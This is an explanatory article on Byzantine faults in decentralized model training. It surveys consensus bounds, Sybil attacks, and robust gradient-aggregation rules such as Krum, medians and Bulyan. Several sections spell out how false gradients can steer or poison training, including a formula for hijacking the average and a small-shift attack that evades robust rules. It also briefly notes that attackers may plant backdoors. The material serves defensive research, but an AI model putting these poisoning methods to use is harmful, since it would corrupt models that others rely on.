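# Byzantine faults in decentralized model training: why systems that assume honest participants fail

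## How many machines train one model, and how they can fail

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a machine keeps running and responding to other machines, but some of what it sends is false. The cause may be an attacker, a programming error or a damaged chip, and the other machines cannot determine which because they receive only the messages. Computer scientists began studying these faults around 1980 for systems in which several computers must work as a single system, such as missile defence.

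The same problem now arises in training AI models. A large model normally trains in one data centre under one owner, but decentralized training spreads the work over machines that belong to many people. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run that anyone could join, in which 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Software for such a run has to cope with machines that vanish without warning. Engineers have workable methods for this, but those methods assume that any machine that replies has computed correctly.

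### One training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed recipe that uses them to turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers. In one training step, a machine takes a batch (a small set of texts), runs it through the model and compares the predictions with the words that really followed. The comparison yields a single number, the error, which is high when the predictions are bad. The machine then works backward through the calculation to find out, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these answers is the gradient, and it has as many entries as the model has parameters. Last comes the update, which moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the error:

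new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient entry

If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.48. Real runs use refinements of this rule, but these also start from the gradient. A run repeats the step many thousands of times, each time starting from the parameters the previous step produced, so a wrong gradient also affects later steps.

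### Dividing the work

The simplest way to use several machines is data parallelism. Each worker (a machine that does part of the training computation) holds a copy of the whole model and processes a different share of the batch, and the workers average their gradients before they update their copies. This averaging step is called all-reduce, and it leaves every worker with the average of all workers' values. If there are two workers and their gradients for some parameter are 2.0 and 3.0, both end up with 2.5. They then apply the same update, so their copies of the model stay identical.

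An all-reduce needs no central machine. In the common ring form, each worker passes pieces of its gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. The workers then pass the finished totals around the ring a second time. Each worker receives mostly partial sums, so it cannot inspect what each of the others contributed.

Data parallelism fails when the model is too large for one machine's memory. Pipeline parallelism solves this by cutting the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each stage to a different worker. Large runs combine the two methods. For example, suppose six workers train two replicas (copies of the model), each cut into three stages. Workers A1, A2 and A3 hold the stages of the first replica, and B1, B2 and B3 hold those of the second. Each replica processes four of the eight texts in the batch.

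A1 runs its four texts through the first stage and sends the resulting block of intermediate numbers, called activations, to A2. A2 runs them through the second stage and sends its own activations to A3, which completes the predictions and computes the error. A3 then computes the gradient for its own parameters and the activation gradient, which describes how the error would have changed if the activations from A2 had been slightly different. A3 sends the activation gradient back to A2, which uses it to compute the gradient for the second stage and another activation gradient for A1. A1 uses that to compute the gradient for the first stage. Meanwhile, B1, B2 and B3 do the same with the other four texts. Each worker now holds a gradient for its own third of the model, and three all-reduces follow, between A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. All six workers then update their parameters, and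 the next batch begins.

Suppose that every number A2 sends is false. A3 works correctly but computes a wrong gradient from A2's activations, and the all-reduce passes half of that error to B3. A1 also computes a wrong gradient, from the activation gradients A2 sends back, and the all-reduce passes that error to B1 in the same way. A2's own gradient reaches B2 through the all-reduce. After a single step, one faulty worker has altered the parameters on the other five.

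### Slow links and pseudo-gradients

Links inside a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, and a training step can take less than a second. A home connection sends a few hundred megabits per second. If every worker held a full copy of a model with 8.6 billion parameters and used two bytes per number, the gradient would take up about 17 gigabytes. A ring all-reduce moves roughly twice that, about 275 gigabits, over each worker's link. At 300 megabits per second, this takes about 15 minutes, or half an hour with four bytes per number. Avraham and colleagues also put a single exchange over home links at tens of minutes. Because every step needs one exchange, the run would in practice never finish.

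The usual solution is to exchange less often. Each worker takes many steps alone, on its own data, and then sends the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. This total is called a pseudo-gradient because the workers use it much as they would a gradient. They average the pseudo-gradients and apply the result to the parameters they all started from. For example, if a parameter starts at 0.50 and two workers move it to 0.40 and 0.46, the changes are −0.10 and −0.04. Their average is −0.07, so both workers continue from 0.43. A pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient, but sending it only once every hundred steps, for example, cuts the transfer time from the quarter of an hour to an average of nine seconds per step.

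The saving makes faults harder to detect, because a pseudo-gradient is the result of a hundred steps that no other machine observed. Checking it by repetition would mean repeating all hundred.

Avraham and colleagues use a related method. Their workers also take local steps, but then average only a small fraction of the parameters at a time, in the background. Traffic between pipeline stages cannot be postponed this way, because A2 cannot begin before A1's activations arrive, so they compress it by a factor of about a hundred.

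### Machines that stop

A crash fault is a failure in which a machine stops or becomes unreachable but never sends a false value. Such faults are routine even in well-run data centres. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to figures cited by Avraham and colleagues. Most of the interruptions came from faulty processors or memory. With standard training software, if a worker disappears during an all-reduce, the others wait until a time limit expires, the job aborts, and the operator restarts it from the last saved copy. Volunteer systems from 2020 onward instead continue with the remaining machines. This works because the others can detect a crash when a machine stops responding, and because whatever that machine sent before it stopped was correct.

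In the general theory of crash faults, a group needs 2f + 1 machines to have a majority left after f of them crash. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presented Raft, a widely used protocol that keeps an identical list of commands on several servers. Raft requires a majority for every decision, so a group of five servers survives the loss of two, but a group of three does not. The majority rule is needed because a server that receives no messages from its peers cannot tell whether they have crashed or the network has broken. If a lone survivor could decide by itself, servers on both sides of a broken link could decide too, and their lists would diverge. Any two majorities share at least one server, which preserves the earlier decision when the later one is made.

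Raft reaches its majorities through an elected leader. Only the leader sends entries to the other servers, and they accept what it sends. If an entry in a server's own list conflicts with one from the leader, the server deletes its own entry and everything after it. This is sensible if servers fail only by stopping, as Ongaro and Ousterhout assume; they promise correct results under "all non-Byzantine conditions". A leader that sent one command to two followers and a different command to the other two would break the guarantee. A defective follower could also do harm. Raft numbers its successive periods of leadership, and a leader steps down whenever it receives a message with a higher number than its own, so a follower that kept sending higher numbers could unseat leader after leader.

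### Machines that send false values

A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may send a plausible false value, send different values to different peers, or behave correctly for a week before going wrong. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) expected both attacks and software errors to make such faults more common. Hardware can also cause them. For example, one processor may read a weak electrical signal on a shared wire as 0 while another reads it as 1.

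Time limits don't catch this kind of fault, because the faulty machine replies on time. In the all-reduce above, two workers held 2.0 and 3.0. If the second sends 300 instead of 3.0, the average becomes 151, both workers apply it, and the software records a successful exchange.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of this fault and gave it its name. A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat", but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. The generals communicate by what the paper calls oral messages. A receiver knows who sent a message and notices when one is missing, but the sender may put anything in it, including a false report of what someone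 else said.

With three generals and one traitor, no method works. Take first the case in which the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, while Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has to attack, since the commander is loyal. Now let the commander be the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same two messages as before. He cannot know which case he is in, so he must attack again. But the same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2, who has an order to retreat from the commander and a report of "attack" from his colleague, and who must therefore retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and the first condition fails. (The three authors warn readers against trusting informal arguments of this sort,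 their own included, and point to an earlier formal proof.)

With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three orders he then has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two copies of the true order and one false report, so he obeys the true order. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and reach the same decision.

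Withstanding f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. The proof reduces every larger case to the case of three generals. For example, if nine generals had a method for withstanding three traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. A single traitor among the three would control only three of the nine parts, so the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

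Requiring only approximate agreement does not escape this bound under the conditions Lamport and colleagues studied. This matters for training because gradients are already noisy, so workers that agreed only roughly might do well enough. In the proof, the commander names an hour of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other. Suppose three generals could do this with one traitor among them. The commander could then use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if he had none either. Because loyal lieutenants' times would be within ten minutes of each other, one could not attack while the other retreated at the first stage. This would solve the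 original problem, which has no solution, so three generals cannot reach even approximate agreement with one traitor among them.

### Signatures, delays and what agreement leaves open

Digital signatures limit what a traitor can do. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs contradictory orders by comparing the orders they received. Three generals can then agree even if one is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues give a signed method that works for any number of traitors, but it depends on timing, because a lieutenant has to know when no more messages will come.

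Machines on the internet do not know the maximum time a message can take to arrive. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks where a limit on message delays exists but is unknown, or where a known limit holds only after some unknown time. They proved that such networks need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f crash faults and 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults, and that signing messages does not reduce the number needed for Byzantine faults.

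Tolerating f Byzantine faults takes f more machines than tolerating f crashes. If f of n machines may stay silent, a protocol can wait for only n − f replies, and any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members. For crash faults, one shared member is enough because it will report the earlier decision correctly, so n − 2f must be at least 1 and n at least 2f + 1. With Byzantine faults, all f faulty machines may be in the overlap and send each group a different value. The overlap then needs at least f + 1 members to guarantee an honest one, so n must be at least 3f + 1. The protocol in the later journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* needs only this minimum and stays correct over networks with unpredictable delays.

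Agreement also requires many messages. To convey one general's value, the oral method uses 9 messages when there are four generals, one of them a traitor, and 156 when there are seven, two of them traitors. In training, every worker has a value to convey, and each value may be gigabytes in size.

The larger difficulty for training is that agreement does not ensure the agreed values are correct. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their methods only make every processor use the same ones. A worker can therefore send the same harmful gradient to all its peers without violating either of the two conditions. For important inputs, they propose having several machines supply the same value and taking a vote. In data parallelism, workers process different texts, so even honest workers compute different gradients and there is no common answer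 to vote for.

### One party, many identities

All these bounds depend on the share of machines that are faulty, but an open run can't reliably count its machines. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one party joins under many identities, so that a system consults the same machine several times as if it were several independent ones. Suppose a run has 30 honest contributors. An attacker who registers 15 identities brings the total to 45, one short of the 46 needed to withstand 15 Byzantine faults, and an attacker who registers 31 holds a majority.

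To join a run, newcomers might have to prove they have resources, for instance by solving a puzzle that keeps one processor busy for an hour. Douceur shows that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest admissible machine can pass ten such tests at once. Unless all participants take the test at the same moment, even a single machine can pass it repeatedly under different names. If a system tolerates a third of its identities being faulty and every attacker can hold ten, it tolerates only one attacker in thirty participants. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large system can rule out Sybil attacks only under assumptions about equal resources and perfect coordination that no real system meets. Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies machines by internet address depends on whoever assigns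 the addresses.

An attacker who has joined a training run, under one name or many, may want to stop the run or make the finished model worse. A subtler aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the model still passes ordinary tests. If the run pays its contributors, some will try to collect the reward without doing the work by sending numbers that only look like a gradient.

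## 2017 and 2018: one false gradient and the first robust averages

A replicated service detects false replies by comparing them. Every replica executes the same commands in the same order, so all honest replicas give the same answer. If at most f replicas are faulty and a client receives the same answer from f + 1 replicas, at least one honest replica must have computed it. In training, even honest workers compute different gradients, so a difference between two gradients doesn't show that either is false.

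*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers two ways of fitting training into the replicated form. The workers could agree on one batch and all process it, but then a hundred machines would do the work of one. They could instead agree on one worker's proposed update, but that worker may be faulty, and the others cannot check that the update came from real data.

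### Paying for a vote

Partial duplication lies between these extremes. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a parameter server, a central machine that sends the current parameters to the workers, collects their gradients and computes the update. In the simpler version, the server divides the workers into groups of r and gives every member of a group the same examples. It then takes the gradient that most members of each group return and adds these gradients together. With 45 workers in groups of three, each group processes a fifteenth of the batch, so each worker does three times as much work as it would without duplication. If one member of a group sends a false gradient, the other two outvote it.

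A guarantee against any s false workers requires groups of 2s + 1, because all s may be in the same group. Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can recover the exact sum of the gradients with less duplication. If only 2s workers processed some example, the s false ones could all report the gradient of a different example. The server would then have s reports of each gradient and no way to tell which was correct.

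A second version of DRACO arranges the examples in a circle and uses the same amount of duplication as the first. Each worker processes 2s + 1 neighbouring examples and sends a weighted sum of their gradients. The server uses the overlaps to identify the workers that sent false sums. In both versions, the server recovers exactly the sum that an all-honest run would have produced, so the finished model is also the same, whatever the data look like.

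Chen and colleagues timed DRACO on 45 rented cloud machines, five of them false, which trained an image classifier called ResNet-152. Their timings add up to about 68 seconds per training step with DRACO and 30 seconds with plain averaging. Computation rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds, but the total only a little more than doubled because sending the gradients took 28 to 39 seconds in either case. In another test, seven of 15 workers were false, so 2s + 1 was 15 and every worker had to process the whole batch. The total time still did not rise much, again because communication took up most of it. A run whose workers exchange pseudo-gradients only occasionally spends a larger share of its time computing, so duplicating the work would slow it by nearly the full factor of 2s + 1.

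*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduced the amount of repeated computation by allowing some false results to win the vote. Its server assigns workers to groups at random, so few groups have a false majority. If one worker in ten is false, about 2.8% of groups of three and 0.9% of groups of five have a false majority. The server then averages the winning gradients in batches and applies one of the robust rules described below to the batch averages, which limits the harm from the remaining false gradients.

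As long as the share of false workers stays below a certain constant, groups of 3 + 2 log₂ q, where q is the number of false workers, leave only a few false winners with high probability. For 64 false workers, groups of 15 are enough, whereas DRACO would need groups of 129. Rajput and colleagues report that accuracy under strong attacks was almost 40% higher than with the robust rules alone.

Fifteen times the computation is still a lot for a run that exists because computing power is scarce. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) reject full duplication for pipelines because it reduces throughput. Voting also works only if honest machines return exactly the same numbers and the server can give the same data to several workers. Rajput and colleagues assume that the server owns all the data, so contributors who train on their own private data cannot take part.

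### Why the plain average fails

Without duplication, the server has to combine n different gradients without knowing which are false. The usual rule is to average them, and a single worker who knows the others' gradients can then set the result to anything. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the gradients, with only the last one false, and let U be the gradient that the attacker wants the server to apply. The average equals U if

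(V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁ + Vₙ) / n = U

and solving this for the last gradient tells the attacker what to send:

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

Suppose five workers each send a gradient value for one parameter, and the four honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2. An attacker who wants an average of −1 sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2. An attacker who doesn't know the other values can't hit an exact target but can still ruin the step. If the false value is −50, the average is (4.2 − 50) / 5 = −9.16, while the honest workers' average is 1.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter rises by 0.0916 when it should have fallen by 0.0105.

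The published version of the 2017 work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), extends the result to every rule that sums the gradients with fixed weights. The attacker only has to divide by the weight that the rule gives the false gradient. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker to give it to.

The formula uses only the sum of the other workers' gradients, so the attacker does not need to know each one. In a ring all-reduce, the last worker to add its numbers to a piece of the gradient has just received that sum for that piece.

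### Krum

One possible repair is for the server to use only the submitted gradient that is closest to the others, meaning the one whose squared distances to the rest have the smallest sum. The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of their squared differences over all parameters. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this selection rule withstands one false worker but not two.

This is because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Suppose a sixth worker joins the five above and is also false. One attacker sends −50 as before, and the other sends −9.16, which is the average of all six values, including its own. No other value can have a smaller total squared distance, so the server picks −9.16, and the two attackers do the same damage that one could do to the plain average.

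A safer rule would examine every subset of n − f gradients, where f is the number of false workers the server must withstand, and choose the most tightly clustered one. But with 30 workers and f = 10, there are about 30 million subsets.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks for a tight cluster without listing the subsets. (It takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.) For each gradient Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

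score(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

The server then applies the gradient with the lowest score. In the example with five workers and f = 1, each value's score depends on its two closest neighbours:

| Value sent | Two closest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
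| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| −50 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 2,590.81 + 2,601 = 5,191.81 |

The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and Krum breaks ties by choosing the worker with the lower number. If the workers are numbered in the order of the table, the result is 1.0.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so tolerating one false worker takes at least five workers in total, and tolerating ten takes at least 23. Under this condition, at least one of the n − f − 2 neighbours of any gradient is honest, so false gradients cannot get a low score merely by clustering together. Each honest gradient also has f + 1 gradients outside its neighbourhood. At least one of these must be honest, so any false gradient inside the neighbourhood is no farther away than some honest one. Krum may still choose a false gradient, but these two facts limit how far it can be from the honest ones.

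The 3f + 1 bound for agreement among equals requires 31 machines to tolerate ten false participants. Krum needs only 23 because a single trusted server chooses the gradient, so the workers don't have to agree with one another.

The formal guarantee concerns the direction of the chosen gradient. If g is the true gradient, the one that the workers would obtain from unlimited data, and F is the gradient that the server applies, Blanchard and colleagues require that

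⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees. Here E[F] is the average of F over the random choice of data, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. (A further condition keeps F from fluctuating too widely.) A rule that meets both conditions lowers the error on average, even though single steps may raise it.

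Krum meets them only if the honest gradients are accurate enough. Their typical distance from g, multiplied by a factor η, must be smaller than the length of g:

η(n, f) = √( 2 × ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

For five workers with one false, η is about 4.2, and the example easily meets the condition. For 30 workers with ten false, η is about 24, so the noise must be less than a twenty-fourth of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If the noise from one training example is as large as the gradient, each worker needs a batch of more than 560 examples. As training approaches a minimum of the error, the true gradient shrinks while the noise generally does not, so the guarantee eventually stops holding.

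Krum also loses the main benefit of having many workers. Averaging a hundred honest gradients removes most of their noise, but Krum applies one gradient and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggested repeating the selection and averaging the chosen gradients, a variant known as multi-Krum. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault later proved in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) that a related rule trains nearly as fast as plain averaging when almost all workers are honest. Theoretical work on multi-Krum continues, for instance in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

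### Medians and trimmed means

Other rules from these two years adapt the median, which statisticians have long used to limit the effect of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately.

The coordinate-wise median takes the workers' middle value for each parameter. In the example, the sorted values are −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. Whatever the false worker sends, the result stays between 1.0 and 1.1. If fewer than half the values are false, the median always stays within the range of the honest ones.

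The trimmed mean discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2 and five workers, the server drops −50 and 1.2, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is again 1.0. If the attacker sends +50 instead, the server drops 50 and 0.9, and the result is 1.1. β must be at least the share of false workers, so the trimmed mean, unlike the median, requires whoever runs the server to have an upper limit on that share.

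The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. It is the point y that minimizes

‖y − V₁‖ + ‖y − V₂‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖

The rule is robust because it uses plain distances, not squared ones, so every gradient pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it lies. If the distances were squared, a gradient's pull would grow with its distance, and a remote false gradient could drag the result anywhere.

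In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), the server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients in each group to reduce noise, and takes the geometric median of these averages. But one false gradient corrupts the average of its whole group, as Yin and colleagues pointed out. With 30 workers in ten groups, five workers sending false gradients, each in a different group, corrupt half the averages, although they are only a sixth of the workers.

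The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server has to approximate it by repeated calculation. In the ResNet-152 test, Chen and colleagues found that this took up to 212 seconds of a step that lasted about 254.

Robustness has a price in accuracy, and Yin and colleagues calculated the lowest possible one. Suppose there are m workers with k examples each and a share α of the workers is false. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and for errors with a single well-defined minimum, no method can bring the parameters closer to their ideal values than

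α/√k + 1/√(km)

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the false workers, and the second is the ordinary uncertainty from limited data. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each worker has enough examples. For 40 workers with 1,500 examples each and 5% of them false, the terms are 0.0013 and 0.0041, so the false workers add less to the error than the limited data does. If the share of false workers stays the same, adding more workers shrinks only the second term.

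### The early experiments

Yin and colleagues tested their rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with the 60,000 training images divided evenly among the workers. The false workers replaced each label y with 9 − y, turning a 0 into a 9, and then computed gradients as usual from the wrong labels. The values they sent were therefore moderate and hard to spot. The table shows how often the trained models recognized new digits correctly. In the last row, the false worker used random labels, and the workers communicated only once, after each had finished training.

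| Model | False workers | Average, no false workers | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one exchange | 1 of 10 | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

The robust rules recovered almost all the lost accuracy with logistic regression, a very simple model. With the small neural network, the median's accuracy was still about seven points below that of the run without false workers. Some of that shortfall may come from using the median rather than from the false workers, but the published figures do not include the median's accuracy when all workers are honest. The experimenters gave the trimmed mean an advantage by setting β to the exact share of false workers.

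The reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) published by NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, describe tests of Krum on MNIST and on a set of 4,601 emails. Krum performed far worse than plain averaging when there were no false workers, but better when a third of the workers were false. One reviewer concluded that averaging would remain the better choice at realistic failure rates and voted against the paper. The reviewer may be right about occasional hardware faults of moderate size but is wrong about deliberate attacks, because one attacker can control the average however many honest workers there are.

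Other objections are harder to answer. Another reviewer noted that one test stopped after 500 steps, before the model had seen every training image once, and that the multi-Krum test averaged exactly as many gradients as there were honest workers, a number nobody would know in practice. The reviewer who voted against the paper also pointed out that Krum does not apply when workers hold different parts of a network.

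Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters, to classify small photographs. At each step, one randomly chosen worker out of 45 sent its gradient multiplied by −100. DRACO reached 90% accuracy, but the geometric median never did, although in theory it should withstand far more than one false worker in 45. Chen and colleagues suggest that the theory may not apply, since it assumes a simpler error function than a neural network's.

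### What the proofs assume

All these rules need an honest majority, and Krum needs slightly more. If false workers outnumber honest ones, the median is a false value and the tightest cluster may be false too. None of the rules can check how many people control the workers, so an attacker with enough identities defeats all of them. Crashed workers also count toward the number of faults a rule can tolerate. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the server treats a missing gradient as a list of zeros, and Chen, Su and Xu count any silent worker as Byzantine. If a tenth of the machines in a volunteer run are offline at any given time, the server can withstand correspondingly fewer attackers.

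The proofs also assume that honest workers draw their data independently from the same source, so that their gradients differ only by chance. If the workers' data come from different sources, the rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because each worker's data affect a different parameter. The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model stops learning.

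The noise in honest gradients must also be limited, and the strictness of that limit matters more as models grow. Yin and colleagues assume that extreme values are rare for each parameter taken separately. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses a weaker assumption, which limits only how widely the gradients spread in any direction. Under that assumption, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean is larger than that of the best possible rules by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, √d is about 93,000. Real gradients may be far from the worst case, but from 2018 onward researchers designed false gradients that exploit the kind of error these rules allow.

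Even for small models, the proofs hardly cover the experiments. Yin and colleagues' proof for the median requires, roughly, that √(d/m) stay below one half, where d is the number of parameters and m the number of workers. There must therefore be more than four times as many workers as parameters, and a logarithmic factor makes the real requirement stricter. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so it would need more than 31,000 workers, and the experiment used 40. The proof for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. The good results in the table are therefore evidence about wrong labels on MNIST, and the proofs do not extend them to other attacks.

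Every rule in this section relies on an honest server. The server sees all the gradients, applies the rule and sends out the new parameters, so a dishonest one could send anything. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server by the classical methods, which fit here because all copies would receive the same gradients and should compute the same result. But each copy would need every worker's full gradient. With 100 workers and a model of 8.6 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each copy would receive about 1.7 terabytes per exchange. A ring all-reduce avoids this traffic by passing on partial sums, but partial sums aren't enough to compute a median or a Krum score.

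## 2018 to 2020: false gradients that look honest

The robust rules of 2017 and 2018 discard gradients that lie far from the others or limit their influence. Some of the early tests used crude attacks, such as a gradient multiplied by −100, which are easy to tell apart from honest gradients. From 2018 onward, researchers showed that a false gradient can do serious harm while staying within the natural spread of the honest ones.

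### One wrong number among millions

Krum scores a gradient by its distance from the others, which combines the differences in all parameters into one number. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that in a large model, the ordinary differences between honest gradients add up to such a large distance that an attacker can put a huge error in a single parameter without standing out.

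Suppose a model has d parameters, and the honest values for each one vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of the values lie within one σ of the average.) Two honest gradients both contain noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ². A false gradient that equals the honest average has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is only about dσ². The attacker can then add an error s to one parameter and still be no farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other, provided that

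dσ² + s² ≤ 2dσ², which means s ≤ σ√d

With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, honest gradients lie about 1.4 apart, and the attacker can shift one parameter by 1, which is a thousand times the honest spread in that parameter. With 8.6 billion parameters, the shift can be 93,000 times the spread.

If the attacker repeats the shift at every step, that parameter drifts far from any useful value. Krum's proof does not rule this out, because it implies only that training eventually settles where the true gradient is close to zero. A neural network's error has many such places, and some of them belong to useless models. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes), El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that their attack badly damaged models trained with Krum or with a rule based on the geometric median.

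The coordinate-wise median blocks this attack, because a shift of 1 is far outside the honest range for that parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed Bulyan, which combines a distance rule with a median. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the gradient it chooses each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

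Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it needs 43 workers to withstand ten false ones, whereas Krum needs 23. With 43 workers, the first stage selects 23 gradients. At most ten of these are false, so most are honest, and the second stage averages the three values nearest the median. The server must still be honest, and more than three quarters of the workers must be too. Bulyan also needs larger batches than plain averaging to train equally well.

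El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, in return, Bulyan reduces the attacker's margin in any one parameter to the order of 1/√d times the overall distance between honest gradients. In the example with a million parameters, that is around 0.001, roughly as much as honest gradients differ in a single parameter. Bulyan does not limit how many parameters can be wrong by that amount at once.

### A small shift in every parameter

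Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, exploited this gap by shifting every parameter slightly. A small shift can reverse an update. If the honest values for a parameter average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, a downward shift of one standard deviation gives −0.8, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

The honest standard deviation also determines how far the attackers can go. In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 workers are false, and all of them send the same value for a parameter. To make that value the median, the attackers need a majority of 26 on their side, so at least two honest workers must happen to have sent values even further from the average. Baruch and colleagues assume that the workers' values follow a normal distribution. They look for the point beyond which only two values in 50 should lie:

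(50 − 2) / 50 = 0.96, which corresponds to 1.75σ

The attackers therefore send μ + 1.75σ, where μ is the average for that parameter. If all workers draw their data from the same source, the attackers can estimate μ and σ from the gradients their own machines compute, without seeing the other workers' gradients.

The figure of 1.75 is somewhat too high, because only the 26 honest workers can fall beyond the false value. One of the NeurIPS reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) bases the fraction on honest workers alone. The fraction is then 24/26, or about 0.92, and the limit falls to about 1.43σ. At 1.75σ, only one honest worker on average would be further out, but the attackers need two.

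The same shift can also defeat Krum. With 51 workers, 12 of them false, and a shift of one standard deviation, Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its 51 − 12 − 2 = 37 nearest neighbours. If the noise in different parameters is independent, the squared distance from an honest gradient to any other gradient, honest or false, is about 2dσ², so an honest gradient scores about 74dσ². The false gradients are identical, so each has 11 neighbours at distance zero and 26 at a squared distance of about 2dσ², for a score of about 52dσ². Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score, which is one of the false ones.

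Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers. Without an attack, their CIFAR-10 model classified 59.6% of new photographs correctly. The table shows the results when about a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The published accuracy losses are relative to that 59.6%, and the last column converts them to absolute figures.

| Server's rule | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
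|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

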